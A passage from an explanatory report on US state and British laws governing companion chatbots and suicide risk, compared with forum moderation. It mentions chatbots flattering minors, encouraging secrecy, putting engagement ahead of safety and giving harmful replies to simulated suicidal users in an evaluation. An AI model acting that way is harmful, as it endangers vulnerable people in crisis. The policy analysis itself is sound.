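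California's wording carries a different risk. Companies must report their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Legislators presumably wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, but a cautious company might bar its chatbot from discussing the subject at all, including asking whether someone is thinking about suicide. That would be a bad result, since chatbots already ask too rarely.

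The annual reports will contain little useful information. Each company must state how many times it referred users to a crisis service, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the figures. If a company reports 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next, it may have more users, more users in crisis or a more sensitive detector. The number won't show how many crises the detector missed, whether the users contacted the service or what else the chatbot wrote.

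Earlier versions of the bill would have required companies to report more. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. Independent auditors would also have checked their compliance, and companies would have had to publish a summary of the findings.

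Another California Legislature analysis describes a version that would also have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use. None of these provisions is in the final law. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, but the analyses do not show that this was why the provisions were dropped.

The states also enforce their laws differently. In California, anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which help fund suicide prevention, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

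New York's law also requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). The reminder would do little for the 24-year-old woman, who probably already knows that her companion is a program.

### Stricter rules for minors

SB 243's rules for minors apply only when a company knows that a user is under 18, so a company that never asks users their age has fewer duties. SB 1119, informally called Adam's Law after the Raines' son, closes this gap by requiring companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. SB 1119 was probably not yet in force in December 2026, because a California law signed in September normally takes effect the following January at the earliest.

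Its supporters include OpenAI. Large companies may prefer one clear law to many lawsuits, and they can afford to comply more easily than small ones. California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that bill would have banned companies from offering minors any companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm.

SB 1119 also requires alerts to parents, which OpenAI and Meta had introduced voluntarily. The requirement will reach more teenagers, but it may also stop some from confiding in a chatbot, especially those who are afraid of a parent. Levy adds that California legislation signed that September requires developers to assess the risks to children, show what they have done about them and submit to an independent audit. Legislators had removed audits from SB 243 a year earlier.

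New York's S. 9051-B sets more detailed limits on what a chatbot may write. When the user is a minor, it bars the chatbot from using flattery, claiming to have human emotions, or encouraging the user to keep conversations secret or avoid professional help. It also bans putting engagement ahead of safety. These rules address several faults that researchers have found in companion chatbots. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

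Some of the other bans could make it harder to help a teenager in crisis. One prohibits using anything a minor disclosed about their health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Suppose a 16-year-old boy writes on Monday that he wants to die, and on Tuesday asks how to give away his guitar. A forum moderator with notes from Monday would be worried. A chatbot that connected the two messages would apparently break the law, because it has no exception for safety. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warnings from one conversation to the next, might have to exclude New York's minors.

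The law also bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what they wrote. "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is probably a direct response to a message about wanting to die, but less clearly a direct response to a vague hint. The attorney general can issue rules under the law, and those rules should make clear that chatbots may ask about safety and remember a crisis.

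Age checks have a drawback for adults too. In the survey of British forums, 59% of respondents felt safe to say anything because nobody knew who they were. New York requires companies to offer at least one method of checking age that either doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. This should help, but some adults may still be less willing to talk about suicide after proving their age.

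Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Idaho's and Nebraska's follow in July, according to a list from WashU Law.

Washington's rules deal most directly with commercial incentives. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, companion chatbots may not form romantic bonds with minors or ask them for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. These practices have no real equivalent on a peer support forum, where members have nothing to sell one another.

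### Federal and British regulators

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that the commission wanted to know how companies evaluate safety and limit harm to children and teenagers. The commission also asked how they make money from users' engagement. Such an inquiry can obtain records that researchers and users never see, but it does not set rules for chatbots.

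Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 was designed around services where people post to one another, such as forums and social media. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, including content that encourages or assists suicide, and remove such content quickly once they know about it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from legal content that promotes suicide or self-harm. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In April 2025, Ofcom opened its first investigation into an individual service under the Act, a suicide forum.

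The Act fits chatbots less well because it mainly concerns what users share with one another. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Act covers characters that users create and share with others, as well as chatbots that search several websites. A private conversation with a company's own character could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties mainly concern harmful content, so they would not necessarily require chatbots to detect a crisis or refer users to help.

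Laws of this kind can also affect the forums that help people. Marshall and colleagues describe researchers' concern that tighter restrictions on discussing mental health could cut people off from support when they already struggle to get care. A small charity that fears a penalty may find it safer to ban all discussion of suicide than to moderate it well.

### What the laws take from forums

The state laws include the parts of moderation that are easiest to write down, such as rules on content, referrals and published policies. New York's complaints website is a little like a forum's report button, but complaints go to the attorney general's office, which may take legal action months later, while a forum moderator might respond to a report the same night. California's alerts to parents resemble the calls Affinity's staff made to emergency contacts, but Affinity's members named those contacts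 themselves, and staff tried to phone the member first.

Neither of the two laws in force requires a trained person to read conversations flagged by software, or sets a time limit for doing so. Nor do they require companies to support any reviewers they employ. These reviewers' work may be harder than a forum moderator's in one respect, because the software removes the ordinary conversations and leaves them with one crisis after another. The laws also don't entitle users to an explanation when a filter cuts off a conversation.

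A practical rule would have outside clinicians read a random sample of conversations from users who had agreed to it, much as the psychologists did for Ash. The clinicians could find missed crises and harmful replies, which a count of referrals does not show. Requiring a person to read every flagged conversation instead would not work at the largest companies, where most flags could be false alarms. Companies that use human reviewers could also publish how long people wait for one, as researchers did for ReachOut.

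Adults need these checks as well. Among the simulated people with a suicide plan in MIRROR-Eval, a 68-year-old widow drew the most harmful behaviour from companion chatbots. New York's ban on output that promotes suicide would not protect her, since it applies only to minors. Moderators on a well-run forum remove replies that promote suicide, whatever the reader's age.
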